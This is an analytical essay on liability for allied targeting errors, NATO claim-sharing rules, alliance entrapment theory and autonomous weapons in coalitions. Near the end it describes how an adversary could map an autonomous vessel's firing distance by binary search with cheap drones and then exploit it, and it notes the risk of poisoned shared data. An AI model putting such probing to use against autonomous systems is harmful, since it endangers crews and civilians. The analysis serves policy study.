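The practical objection is weak, because the ministry admits that it never examined the files journalists had found on individual victims. The worry about setting a precedent deserves more attention, but the Netherlands had already set one. In September 2015, Dutch jets acting on faulty coalition intelligence bombed Basim Razzo's home near Mosul, killing his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. Razzo refused the $15,000 that the United States offered him. In 2020 the Netherlands paid him about €1 million, according to press reports, without accepting liability.

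The ministry could distinguish the two cases because the factory was a military target and Razzo's house never was. So far, the Dutch seem to pay individuals when the target was wrong, but not when the target was right and the damage far exceeded the forecast. If A followed that practice, it would pay the families of the eight people on the fishing boat.

### Evidence that an ally holds

Eleven people from Hawija are suing the Dutch state for taking too great a risk with civilian lives. The state replied that an analysis before the attack had predicted at most some damage to a neighbouring building. But PAX's *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case* reports that the state could not give the judges the supporting documents, because most were classified and belonged to the United States.

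On 17 January 2024 the District Court of The Hague ruled in an interim judgment that this was not enough and told the state to substantiate its claim that the Dutch military could not have known the bombing would hit civilians. It left a different panel of judges to decide what the state may withhold. That remains the latest published ruling on the substance. In July 2026 the ministry was still waiting for a judgment on whether the attack was lawful.

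A state risks liability when it cannot document its decision, as an earlier case shows. In 2007 Dutch forces bombed a walled compound during a battle at Chora, in Afghanistan, and said the Taliban had been using it to attack NATO troops. The District Court of The Hague (2022) found that the state's reports and logs for the hours before the attack did not support this. The court therefore assumed that the bombing had breached the rule on distinguishing civilians from fighters. The state did not appeal and agreed to pay damages, according to Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims of 2007 Afghanistan Attack*.

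A partner that strikes on an ally's intelligence could lose in the same way, even if the intelligence was good. For A's vessel, the equivalent of the targeting file would include B's training images and C's radar recordings. If B refused to release the images, A might be unable to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

### Mosul

On 22 March 2016, Dutch F-16s bombed a building at the University of Mosul, killing two men, four women and a child. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had gathered the intelligence and planned the strike. People chose the target and flew the aircraft, as they had at Hawija.

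The planners believed that members of Islamic State and their families were living in the building. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*, they had last updated this intelligence seven weeks before the attack. By the time of the attack, the fighters had apparently left, and two families were moving out to escape the bombing nearby. The estimate of the risk to civilians was equally old. Seven weeks was still within the coalition's limit, which remains classified. The fault lay in the age of the data, which would have been just as dangerous if software had selected the target.

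Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, raised the case with the American military in 2017. CENTCOM rated the allegation "non-credible" because it had too little information to judge. As a result, nobody in the coalition told the Netherlands that its aircraft might have killed civilians, and the Dutch learned of it from journalists in 2023. The families held the Dutch state liable the same year, according to their lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira.

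Dutch investigators then went to Mosul and interviewed witnesses and relatives. In March 2026 the ministry accepted that seven civilians had "in all likelihood" died and that the building had not been a legitimate target, according to PAX's *The Netherlands offers apologies and compensation to the families of the victims*. The ministry apologised and offered the families compensation. It offered nothing to two people who suffered burns while trying to rescue relatives from the building, because it could not verify their injuries and did not regard them as a direct result of the attack.

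CENTCOM still rates the allegation "non-credible", so the two governments officially disagree about the strike, and the one that supplied the faulty intelligence denies the harm. They disagree largely because of how they investigated. At first both looked only at aerial footage, and Just Security cites an internal American review in which such footage had missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases that investigators on the ground later confirmed.

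The Netherlands was also the obvious state to hold responsible in law, because its pilots dropped the bombs. The United States would be responsible for assisting only if it had known that the attack would be unlawful, and an outdated file suggests that it did not. There is no public sign that the Netherlands has asked the United States to contribute to the compensation. If A follows the Dutch example, A alone will pay for the fishing boat, even if B's images caused the error.

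### The school at Minab

Automation may have played a larger part in the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. Just Security calls it an alleged American strike and puts the dead at over 160, mostly children. It says the likely cause was an old map that showed the school as part of a military site, although satellite images had shown a wall between them since 2016. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) counts about 120 children among the dead and reports that Maven, Palantir's targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but nobody has published evidence of what Maven contributed to this strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software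 was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, the model had played. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

### A Tornado that looked like a missile

The closest real parallel to A's vessel is a 2003 incident in which the victims belonged to the coalition. On 23 March, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

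A Patriot battery defends an area against missiles and aircraft, and its software classifies whatever the radar picks up. A British board of inquiry reconstructed what happened in findings that the Ministry of Defence published in 2004. The Tornado was descending towards the battery, and its flight met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The screen therefore showed the battery's crew a missile heading for them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

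The software made the mistake, but a human launched the missile. The board found several reasons why the crew did not catch the error:

- The criteria were broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not only those that Iraq might have had.
- The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had done little to teach them to recognise false alarms.
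- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the wider air traffic.

If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. The board also found that, on the British side, the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, perhaps without warning the pilot.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot operated largely automatically, which suits a defence against massed missile attacks. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. When real threats are so rare, a large share of even a very accurate classifier's alarms are false. If it mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over the campaign,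 and nearly a third of all its alarms would be false even if it caught all nine missiles. A crew that trusted every alarm would eventually shoot down a friendly aircraft. Ten days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot battery destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Attribution was simple because an American crew had fired an American weapon, but compensation was much harder to obtain. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for negligence, excludes claims that arise from wartime combat or in a foreign country. A British court would normally have had to grant the United States immunity.

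The families could turn to their own government. Britain pays pensions to the dependants of service personnel who die as a result of their service, without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. To obtain full damages, the families would have had to show that the Ministry of Defence was negligent, for example in sending out an aircraft with unreliable identification equipment. They would also have had to overcome combat immunity, the rule that the armed forces owe no duty of care for decisions in battle. Two days after the Tornado's loss, one British tank fired on another and killed two soldiers. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the Supreme Court read combat immunity narrowly and refused to throw out claims that the ministry should have provided better identification equipment and training before the battle.

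An error like this can happen without software. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Later reports suggest that a human pilot may have been responsible. According to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, a Kuwaiti fighter may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, though neither government has confirmed this. In its statement, CENTCOM thanked the Kuwaiti forces for their support and did not mention payment for the aircraft.

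### NATO's formula for sharing claims

The Dutch ministry's policy is to follow a coalition's compensation rules if the coalition has any, and otherwise to decide case by case. NATO agreed on such rules in 1951, in Article VIII of its Status of Forces Agreement, which governs one member's troops in another member's territory. The visiting force's government is the "sending state", and the host is the "receiving state".

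The article begins with waivers. If one member's forces damage another's military equipment while on NATO business, the owner bears the loss. Members also give up their claims against one another for the death or injury of service personnel on duty. This waiver covers the state's own claims and does not by itself bar a claim by the family.

The second part deals with outsiders. If a visiting force injures someone while on official duty, the victim claims from the host under the host's own law, as if the host's forces had done the damage, and does not have to pursue a foreign government. The host pays, then bills the sending state. If a single sending state is responsible, it reimburses 75%. The host bears the other 25%, so it has a reason not to overpay.

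If several states are responsible, they pay equal shares. If the host is not one of them, it pays half as much as each sending state. For example, if two sending states alone are responsible for a loss of 12 million, each pays 4.8 million and the host pays 2.4 million.

| Who is responsible (loss of 12 million) | First sending state | Second sending state | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sending state | 9 | – | 3 |
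| One sending state and the host | 6 | – | 6 |
| Two sending states | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Two sending states and the host | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Forces of two sending states, impossible to tell which | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Forces of all three, impossible to tell which | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The formula does not adjust for degrees of fault, so a state that was 90% to blame pays the same as one that was 10% to blame. It also gives a sending state a strong reason to implicate a partner. A sending state pays 9 million if it alone is responsible, but only 4.8 million if it can show that a second visiting force was also responsible.

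The rule on untraceable damage would be useful for shared autonomous systems. Suppose A and B both fly drones with the same jointly trained model over an exercise area in C, and one of the drones crashes into a farm and burns. In an ordinary negligence case, the farmer might lose because he can't prove whose drone it was. Under Article VIII, the farmer claims compensation from C, and the three governments share the cost without having to identify the drone's owner.

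But the rule applies only when it is unclear which armed force did the damage. When A's vessel sank the fishing boat, everyone knew whose vessel it was, but not whose data or radar had caused the error. Article VIII does not address a partner that supplied a faulty model from its own territory. Unless B's force was itself legally responsible for the damage, A would bear the sending states' share alone.

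The formula worked as intended after a 1998 disaster in Italy, when an American military jet on a training flight cut the cable of a ski lift near Cavalese and killed twenty people. The jet had a human pilot and no autonomous system. After a proposal in the US Congress to pay the families directly failed, Italy compensated them in 1999 at roughly $2 million for each victim, and the United States reimbursed Italy for 75%.

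Article VIII covers only damage in the host's territory, so it would not apply if the fishing boat sank on the high seas. Even if the boat sank in C's waters and all the states involved were in NATO, the formula would cover the eight deaths but not the boat, because it excludes most claims over the operation of ships. It also excludes war damage in hostilities under the North Atlantic Treaty. It could not have helped the victims at Hawija or Mosul, since Iraq is not a party. The best rules for sharing the cost of a mistake therefore apply mainly to peacetime accidents.

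### Knock-for-knock

Oil companies and their contractors use a similar device called a "knock-for-knock" clause. Each company bears the cost of damage to its own property and of death or injury among its own workers, whoever was at fault, and promises to cover the other company against claims for those losses. Each can then insure its own property and workers, and they need not argue over the cause of every accident.

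English courts enforce these clauses even when the result looks harsh. In *The A Turtle* (2008), a tug ran out of fuel while towing an oil rig across the South Atlantic. The crew had to let the rig go, and it ran aground on Tristan da Cunha. The tug's owner had not provided enough fuel, but the towing contract made the rig's owner bear the loss. The judge indicated that the clause would not protect a tug owner who abandoned a tow to take a better-paid job.

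Under these clauses, workers' families can be compensated before the companies settle who will finally pay. This happened after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 men. The operator compensated the families, although most of the dead had worked for contractors, which had promised to cover claims over their own employees. The dispute between the companies lasted until 2002, when the House of Lords held that the contractors had to reimburse the operator even though its insurers had already paid.

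A clause of this kind between X, Y and Z would work well for damage inside the venture. If X's purchasing program wiped Y's stock records at a cost of 2 million, Y would claim on its own insurance, and nobody would have to work out whether X's instructions or Y's data had caused the error. This helps when the cause lies in a jointly trained model and may be impossible to find.

The clause would not apply to the warehouse company's loss of 12 million, because that company never agreed to it. Offshore contracts commonly leave each company to pay outsiders according to its own fault, so the three firms would again be disputing the shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. A formula like NATO's would avoid that dispute. If all three counted as responsible, each would owe 4 million, but Z would then be paying a third of the loss for missing two alerts. X's insolvency would also defeat the formula, since equal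 shares are only useful if every partner can pay. Governments rarely go bankrupt, which is one reason the arrangement suits them better than it would the three firms.

Knock-for-knock also gives X less reason to test its program before connecting it to Y's systems, because X never pays for damage to them. This matters less on an oil rig, where the same explosion can harm every firm's workers and equipment, but X's program could ruin Y's records without damaging anything of X's. The firms could exclude gross negligence from the clause, but they would then have to argue about fault again, as BP and Anadarko did after the Macondo blowout.

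## What alliance theory says about being drawn into a partner's war

D may still attack C's port even if a cost-sharing formula settles what A, B and C owe the families of the dead. Alliance theory deals with that danger. Most of it concerns how governments decide how far to back an ally, and it starts from the observation that the steps a government takes to avoid losing an ally tend to increase its risk of having to fight beside that ally.

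### Support and restraint

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) uses the term "alliance security dilemma" for a state's choice between backing its ally firmly and holding back. Firm backing gives the ally less reason to leave but may make it more intransigent and aggressive. Holding back keeps the state out of the ally's quarrels, but the ally may later abandon it. C would face this choice if D threatened to retaliate for the sinking.

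| C's choice | Risk that A abandons C | Risk that A draws C into a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Support: keep the port open and defend A in public | Lower, because A values a loyal host | Higher, because A may take more chances and D may treat C as an enemy |
| Restraint: close the port until A retests the vessel | Higher, because A may find another host and feel it owes C nothing | Lower, because A loses a nearby base and D has less reason to strike C |

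In 1986 the United States suspended its promise to defend New Zealand because New Zealand had barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its ports.

Snyder notes that a state has more bargaining power over its ally when its commitment is weak and ambiguous, but more leverage over an opponent when the commitment is firm and explicit. The state therefore has to restrain its ally without alienating it and deter the opponent without provoking it. Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, tried to do both in July 1914. His clear warning to Germany came too late to affect German decisions, and historians disagree about whether taking a clear position earlier, for or against intervention, would have prevented the war.

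Snyder's *Alliance politics* (1997) developed the theory from European cases between 1879 and 1914, including 22 episodes of bargaining between allies. Most of those allies were great powers, so the theory needs some adjustment for a small state that rents out a port.

### Entanglement and entrapment

Snyder uses "entrapment" for any case in which an ally drags a state into a conflict over interests the state shares only partly or not at all. Tongfi Kim (2011), in *Why Alliances Entangle But Seldom Entrap States*, limits the term to conflicts that the ally brought on through a risky or offensive policy that the alliance agreement did not cover. If D attacks A without provocation and C has promised to defend A, C is entangled but not entrapped. C is entrapped if A sends its vessel into D's harbour to provoke a fight and C is drawn into it.

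Kim thinks entrapment is rare because governments anticipate the risk when they negotiate an alliance and limit what they promise. For example, the 1954 defence treaty between the United States and the Nationalist government on Taiwan covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, but did not automatically cover the small islands that the Nationalists held just off the Chinese mainland. In an accompanying exchange of notes, the Nationalists also accepted that they would use force only by joint agreement, except in emergency self-defence. A state that has made such a limited promise can stay out of a reckless war without breaking its word, and its reputation suffers less. Its ally knows this and has less reason to take risks. The stronger partner can usually get such terms because the weaker one needs the alliance more.

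These terms also limit moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the losses. For example, an ally sure of rescue may provoke its neighbour. In *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) report that states in conditional alliances have generally been less likely to start conflicts. They add that an American alliance could still lead an individual state to adopt risky policies.

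### Chain gangs

Conditions help less when a state's own security depends on its ally. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990; Jack Snyder, not Glenn) describes this problem among great powers of similar strength that need one another to survive. None can restrain a reckless ally by threatening to stay out of the war, because that ally's defeat would badly damage the security of the others. They are like prisoners chained together, who all go over the edge if one stumbles. In the standard example, once Austria-Hungary went to war in 1914, Germany had to follow or face being alone in the middle of Europe.

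The same kind of system produced the opposite behaviour in the 1930s, when Britain and France each hoped that somebody else would take on the burden of stopping Hitler. Christensen and Snyder attribute the difference to governments' beliefs about warfare. Before 1914, governments wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage, so they thought an ally might collapse quickly and needed help at once. Before 1939, they believed, also wrongly, that defenders had the advantage, so waiting seemed safe.

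A superpower has less to fear from being drawn into an ally's war, since it can survive the loss of a small ally. If C's own defence depends on A's navy, though, its threat to let A fight D alone is hard to believe. The standard example of a state being drawn in is also disputed, because many historians now think that Germany wanted war in 1914 and did not need Austria-Hungary to pull it in.

### Luring a protector

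A weak state may also set out to draw a strong one into a war. *How to entrap your protector* argues that the Ottoman Empire did this to Britain in 1853. Its definition of entrapment is even wider than Glenn Snyder's. It covers informal partnerships as well as alliances, and includes any process by which one partner leads another to fight over issues it would otherwise have left alone.

Russia had demanded a formal right to protect the Ottoman Empire's 12 million Orthodox Christians, and it occupied two of the empire's provinces on the Danube when the sultan refused. Britain had promised for years to uphold the empire's "integrity and independence", but no treaty defined the limits of that support, and Britain was prepared to fight only for the straits that lead out of the Black Sea.

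The Ottoman leaders knew they could not win alone. They had about 82,000 regular troops on the Danube, and Russia could send 300,000 or more. The foreign minister, Mustafa Reshid Pasha, proposed to "lure in" the great powers, and the ruling council eventually agreed. The empire declared war, opened a second front in the Caucasus and sent a weak flotilla to supply it. Russia destroyed the flotilla at Sinope in November 1853, killing about 4,000 sailors. After that, the British government could not easily abandon the empire without being punished at home. Its fleet entered the Black Sea in January 1854, and Britain was already committed by the time a formal alliance followed in March.

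The prime minister, Lord Aberdeen, complained that "step by step they have drawn us into a position" in which Britain was more or less committed. Reshid's words are unusually direct evidence of a plan, but other Ottoman factions wanted to fight alone, and not everything went to plan. Britain itself had urged the Ottomans to keep their largest warships out of the flotilla, which made the disaster at Sinope more likely.

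The case is only one crisis, but it exposes a weakness in Kim's argument, because escape clauses can protect a state only if it has a treaty. If A, B and C patrol under an informal understanding, C may agree first to refuelling, then to a radar feed and then to repairs under fire, without ever deciding to join a war.

### What the American record shows

Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined every American military conflict since 1948, when the United States signed its first peacetime alliance. He asked how far formal alliance commitments had driven American involvement. Over 65 years, during which the country had more than 60 allies, he found only five apparent cases of entanglement:

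- the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954;
- the Vietnam War;
- the intervention in Bosnia;
- the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96;
- the intervention in Kosovo.

Beckley considers even these doubtful. In each case, the United States had other important motives, limited its support, listened to allies who urged caution, or deterred both sides from escalating, and in some cases all four were true. He also found at least four cases in which alliances prevented the United States from escalating, and seven in which it went back on a commitment or stopped an ally from attacking. When the United States has overreached, he mostly blames its own leaders for exaggerating threats and defining its interests too broadly.

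Beckley admits that his sample is biased because it contains only conflicts and leaves out crises in which an alliance kept the peace. This probably makes alliances look more dangerous than they are, which strengthens his case. But his count also gives a naval stand-off the same weight as the Vietnam War, which killed more than 58,000 Americans. The political scientist Dan Drezner, quoted in The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances*, remarked that Vietnam is a pretty big exception.

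A more basic difficulty is separating an alliance's influence from the interests a state would have had anyway. Beckley attributes most joint wars to interests that the United States and its allies already shared. Priebe and colleagues count it as entanglement when the United States adopts an ally's interests as its own or fights to protect its reputation for keeping promises. On that basis, they conclude that entanglement contributed to the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya and to two lesser conflicts in the Taiwan Strait, though it was never the only cause. They found no war in which the United States fought for a partner that had behaved aggressively because the U.S. commitment emboldened it.

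The two lists overlap only in part, and deciding who drew whom into a war depends heavily on judgment. Beckley lists Kosovo as a war that allies might have drawn the United States into, while *How to entrap your protector* cites it as one that the United States drew its allies into.

Wan (2026), in *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?*, argues that alliances are the more immediate cause of wars between leading powers, and that war between the United States and China is less likely now because Washington has loosened its alliances and Beijing avoids binding ones. Beckley's data cannot refute this because the period he studied includes no war on the scale of the First World War. His findings are better evidence that a superpower can usually avoid being dragged into smaller wars, but they give its allies much less reason to expect the same.

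### Weaker partners

A weak ally has more to fear from both dangers, because it needs the alliance and has little influence over what its partner does. Kim's example is Japan in the late 1950s. The 1951 security treaty let American forces use their Japanese bases for operations elsewhere in the Far East and gave Japan no formal say. Japan feared being drawn into an American conflict with China or the Soviet Union. When the two countries revised the treaty in 1960, the United States promised to consult Japan before using the bases for combat operations elsewhere. A secret minute made an exception for an emergency in Korea, one of the most likely reasons to use the bases.

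South Korea has had to manage the risk of being drawn into an American war several times. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) examines three crises in which the United States considered using force against North Korea's nuclear programme. North Korea would probably have responded by attacking the South. Seoul consulted Washington, sought help from other countries and made offers to North Korea, but never seriously threatened to leave the alliance.

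| Crisis | Washington | Other countries | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–94 | Postponed talks on deploying Patriot missiles; opposed a rapid build-up of troops | Worked with China at the United Nations; persuaded Russia to stop supplying arms to the North | Agreed to cancel a military exercise and to pay most of the cost of a nuclear deal |
| 2002–05 | Sought President Bush's assurance that he did not intend to strike | Promoted six-country talks that brought both sides to the table | Offered fertiliser and 2 million kilowatts of electricity |
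| 2017–18 | Insisted on consent, or at least consultation, before any strike | Repaired relations with China; courted South-East Asian governments | Suggested pausing exercises before the Winter Olympics; signed a military agreement |

Seoul combined these efforts with displays of loyalty. It sent troops to Iraq in 2004 despite protests at home, partly to get its views on North Korea heard. Party politics does not fully explain the pattern, since President Kim Young-sam, a conservative, began the first crisis as a hardliner and turned to restraint as war became more likely.

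None of the three crises led to war, but Peh and colleagues do not claim that South Korea's methods were the reason. They set out only to identify the methods, and they acknowledge that in 1994 former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang and North Korea's own calculations also mattered. A better test of whether the methods work would include crises in which a weak ally tried them and failed.

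### The Gulf states in 2026

The war on Iran is close to such a test. In January 2026, according to media reports cited in Alhurra's *Iran's Strikes on the Gulf States*, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait and Oman told Washington it could not use their bases or airspace to attack Iran. Gause (2026), in *American Bases in the Gulf*, writes that all the Gulf governments refused to let American forces launch attacks from their territory but allowed other uses, such as refuelling. Iran's Press TV called the Saudi refusal "initial", which hints that Riyadh later gave way, but this is weak evidence because Press TV is a state broadcaster of one of the warring parties.

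The refusals did not protect the Gulf states. Iran had warned that it would treat every American base in the region as a legitimate target if the United States attacked (The New Arab, *The US MENA military bases in the crosshairs of Iran's missiles*). The United States and Israel struck on 28 February, and Iran began hitting its Gulf neighbours less than three hours later (Cengiz, Battaloglu and Al Qawasmi, *The U.S./Israel War against Iran and its Implications on GCC Security*). That day, air defences were active in Qatar, the Emirates, Bahrain, Kuwait, Jordan, Iraq and Saudi Arabia, and falling debris killed at least one civilian in Abu Dhabi (The New Arab, *Gulf states on frontlines of Israel-US war on Iran*, 2026). In October, Reuters published a count of at least 135 attacks on 84 critical infrastructure sites (cited in AGSI, *U.S. Bases in the Gulf Have Lost Their Sanctuary*).

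Gulf governments had promised to stay out of this war, so no pledge to fight drew them in. It is less clear whether hosting American bases did. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf states might want to shut down US bases* (2026), from an institute that favours a smaller American military role abroad, argues that the American presence has become a liability for many of its hosts. Gause disagrees, pointing out that Iran also hit hotels, civilian airports, pipelines and a desalination plant to hurt the world economy and so pressure Washington. He thinks Iran would have attacked these states even without the bases, because they are central to the energy trade and have tied themselves closely to the United States.

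The range of targets supports Gause, but Jordan is harder for him to explain because it exports very little energy and still came under fire on the first day. Jordan's case does not prove that the bases were to blame either, since the country hosts American forces but also lies under the flight path between Iran and Israel. Axios' *Iran retaliates after U.S.–Israel strikes, triggering fallout across Middle East* (2026) mentions both. A fair comparison would need a rich Gulf oil exporter that was close to Washington but hosted no American forces, and none exists.

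On either explanation, the Gulf states suffered something close to entrapment in the narrow sense, because their partner chose to start the war. They also had less choice about joining it than the states Beckley studied. The United States could decide whether to fight in Vietnam, whereas Iran brought Kuwait into the war even though Kuwait had stressed that it wanted no role. Kuwaiti forces then shot down three American fighters by mistake.

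The bases did benefit their hosts for a long time. Gause counts very few attacks by other states on the Gulf monarchies in the three decades before 2025, and he thinks deterrence failed in 2026 because Washington had turned from protecting the existing order to overthrowing the Iranian regime. A host can therefore be right to accept a base and still suffer for it later if its partner's aims change.

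Al Lawati and Anderson (2026) report in *Gulf leaders meet Trump with two fears* that by September the hosts feared both more war and less American protection, the two sides of Snyder's dilemma. The hosts had talked Trump out of a major escalation once before, so they had some influence, but not enough to prevent the war. Their fear of losing protection also had a practical basis. AGSI reports that the war had used up an estimated half to two-thirds of some American interceptor stocks, and that ships had moved to Diego Garcia, more than 2,000 miles away, because of damage to the naval base in Bahrain.

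### Ways of staying out

States have used five main devices to avoid fighting an ally's war:

- **Loopholes.** A treaty can limit the territory it covers or the help it requires. NATO's Article 5 obliges each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary". In 2020 Russia stayed out of Armenia's war with Azerbaijan on the ground that their treaty did not cover Nagorno-Karabakh, where the fighting was.
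- **Delay.** Seoul put off the Patriot talks in 1994 while diplomacy continued. This works only if the crisis moves slowly enough, which it may not when machines do the fighting.
- **Consultation.** A partner can insist on a discussion before its ally acts, as Japan did in 1960. The right to be consulted is not a veto, and exceptions can empty it.
- **Restraint.** Washington has used military and economic aid to stop partners from starting wars, with both successes and failures, according to Priebe and colleagues. Weak allies have less to withhold, so they often work together. In the crisis of 1954–55, Australia, Canada and New Zealand pressed the United States to make the Nationalists leave the disputed islands.
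- **Reneging.** A state can simply break its promise. France had a treaty to defend Czechoslovakia but abandoned it in 1938, then went to war with Germany a year later without the Czechoslovak army.

Reneging also affects how other partners behave. In *Crafting Commitment*, Leppo surveyed South Koreans and found that an unreliable ally reduced their trust in the alliance and made them want less military integration.

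All five devices assume that a state can stay out of a war by declining to fight. C could use them all and still lose its port, because D may count the refuelling and the radar feed as participation. The Gulf governments forbade attacks from their bases but allowed refuelling, and this did not protect them from Iran. C would be safer if it withdrew all its support before the shooting began and made sure D knew. But if Gause is right about the Gulf, even that might not protect C when its location or its ties to A make it worth attacking.

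## Whether autonomous systems make allies easier to draw in

Delay and consultation can keep C out of A's war only if C has time to use them. Some writers argue that autonomous weapons take that time away. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), by the researcher Burak Oktenli, calls the danger "entrapment at machine speed". An ally's autonomous system opens fire, and the United States inherits an escalation it never chose, before the allies can hold the consultations they had promised each other. The argument has four premises:

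1. A partner's system can use force before the allies confer.
2. The adversary treats that act as the coalition's.
3. The adversary's reply falls on the other partners.
4. The usual ways of staying out need time that the partners no longer have.

Oktenli worries about the United States, but the premises fit C at least as well, since C has less influence over its partners.

Valášek (2017), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Disrupt Alliances*, warned that allies would lose their say in how a war is fought once drone swarms changed their targets and tactics in real time. If the drones killed civilians, governments would be blamed for something they had not controlled. But Valášek expected this to make allies more reluctant to join the fight in the first place, which is closer to abandonment than to entrapment. Both predictions could come true, because fear of a partner's autonomous systems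 may keep one state out of a coalition without helping another that has already joined.

### Firing before the allies confer

Governments have long let defensive weapons fire without an allied meeting, because they agree beforehand on when the weapons may fire. NATO recently extended such standing orders. RUSI's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron* (2026) describes a steady rise over 18 months in Russian drones entering members' airspace, along with some stray Ukrainian ones. Racurs' *NATO fighters get permission to destroy drones over the Baltic states* (2026) reports that the allies decided at their Ankara summit in July 2026 to let fighter pilots destroy drones that threatened the Baltic states. The allies can then consult after the incident. NATO (2026) reports that they met on 12 August to discuss violations of Polish and Romanian airspace.

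The allies have been much slower to agree on firing outside their own territory. B.T.'s *Nato-lande er uenige om nedskydning af droner over Ukraine* (2026) reports that three Russian missiles entered Polish airspace on 20 November. On 1 December NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that members still disagreed about shooting down drones and missiles over Ukraine.

These orders are for human pilots, but an order for an autonomous interceptor could work the same way, and the allies would still have conferred, only earlier. The first premise is more worrying for a system free to choose offensive targets, but governments have good reasons to keep such systems out of a crisis. According to an assessment by Harvard's Belfer Center, the United States is unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because of the risk of escalation and the opacity of advanced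 AI models.

A defensive system can start a crisis. Puscas, in *AI and International Security* (2023), imagines an air defence system that mistakes an unusual glare on the horizon for a missile attack and begins launching interceptors eight seconds later. Other states' warning systems detect the launch, and their governments may order a counter-attack. In 2003, the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado was also defending itself.

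Consultation is better at preventing inadvertent escalation than accidental escalation. NDU Press (2023) defines accidental escalation as starting with an unintended event, and inadvertent escalation as starting with a deliberate act that a state does not expect the other side to find escalatory. If A wanted to move the patrol closer to D's coast, B and C could warn that D might see this as a blockade. They could not have discussed the sinking in advance, because nobody planned it. An extra hour would have prevented the sinking only if someone had used the time to look at the boat.

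### How AI affects allied decisions

*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg 2020) gave the fullest early account of how military AI could hinder an alliance. Some of the obstacles it describes have since shrunk and others have grown.

AI might divide NATO members by capability, as precision-guided weapons did in the 1999 air war over Kosovo, when many members had few of them and a handful of allies did most of the work. NATO's purchase of the Maven software has narrowed the gap at headquarters, where officers from different countries can use the same system, but it has not given their national forces the same equipment.

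States were also reluctant to share data, because it can reveal how they gather intelligence or help a partner do something they oppose. Turkey, for example, may have used intelligence meant for operations against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria. The three AUKUS partners have since gone much further, combining their datasets and exchanging models between aircraft, but they are unusually close allies. Lin-Greenberg also warned that a rival could corrupt the data of the member with the weakest security, and that sharing could then spread the error through the whole alliance's systems.

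The third obstacle was time. In a 2019 American exercise, a network detected a simulated enemy ship, used AI to choose the best platform to attack it, and passed the target to a destroyer. A national commander has to keep up with such a system, but allies also have to agree with one another. This problem had grown by the war on Iran, when the American strikes that Maven supported averaged at least one every 86 seconds for a whole day. No allied council could debate targets at that rate, even with people approving each strike.

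Trust in AI also varied by country. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 25% of Americans trusted AI, compared with 17% of South Koreans and 13% of Japanese. For the people who use the systems, military training may matter more than national opinion. Kahn (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 West Point cadets with a demographically similar sample of the public in several countries and found that the cadets' trust in AI advice was better calibrated. But the disputes over Maven in Germany and France have mostly been about depending on an American company, and training cannot change that dependence.

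### How an adversary reads a mixed patrol

Suppose B and C add autonomous vessels of their own. A's vessels are allowed to fire at any boat that ignores a warning and comes too close. B's need human approval first, and C's are not allowed to fire at all. Oktenli argues that an adversary could exploit such differences by staging provocations that one member's systems would respond to and another's would not, then learning the rules from the responses.

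If A's vessel opens fire at some fixed distance under 1,600 metres, D could quickly find that distance to within 50 metres with five cheap uncrewed boats, using each one to halve the remaining range of possible distances. D could then slip past on C's side of the formation, where no vessel will fire. It could also send a crewed boat just inside A's limit to provoke an incident. This second use is more dangerous for B and C, because D would choose when the "accident" happened.

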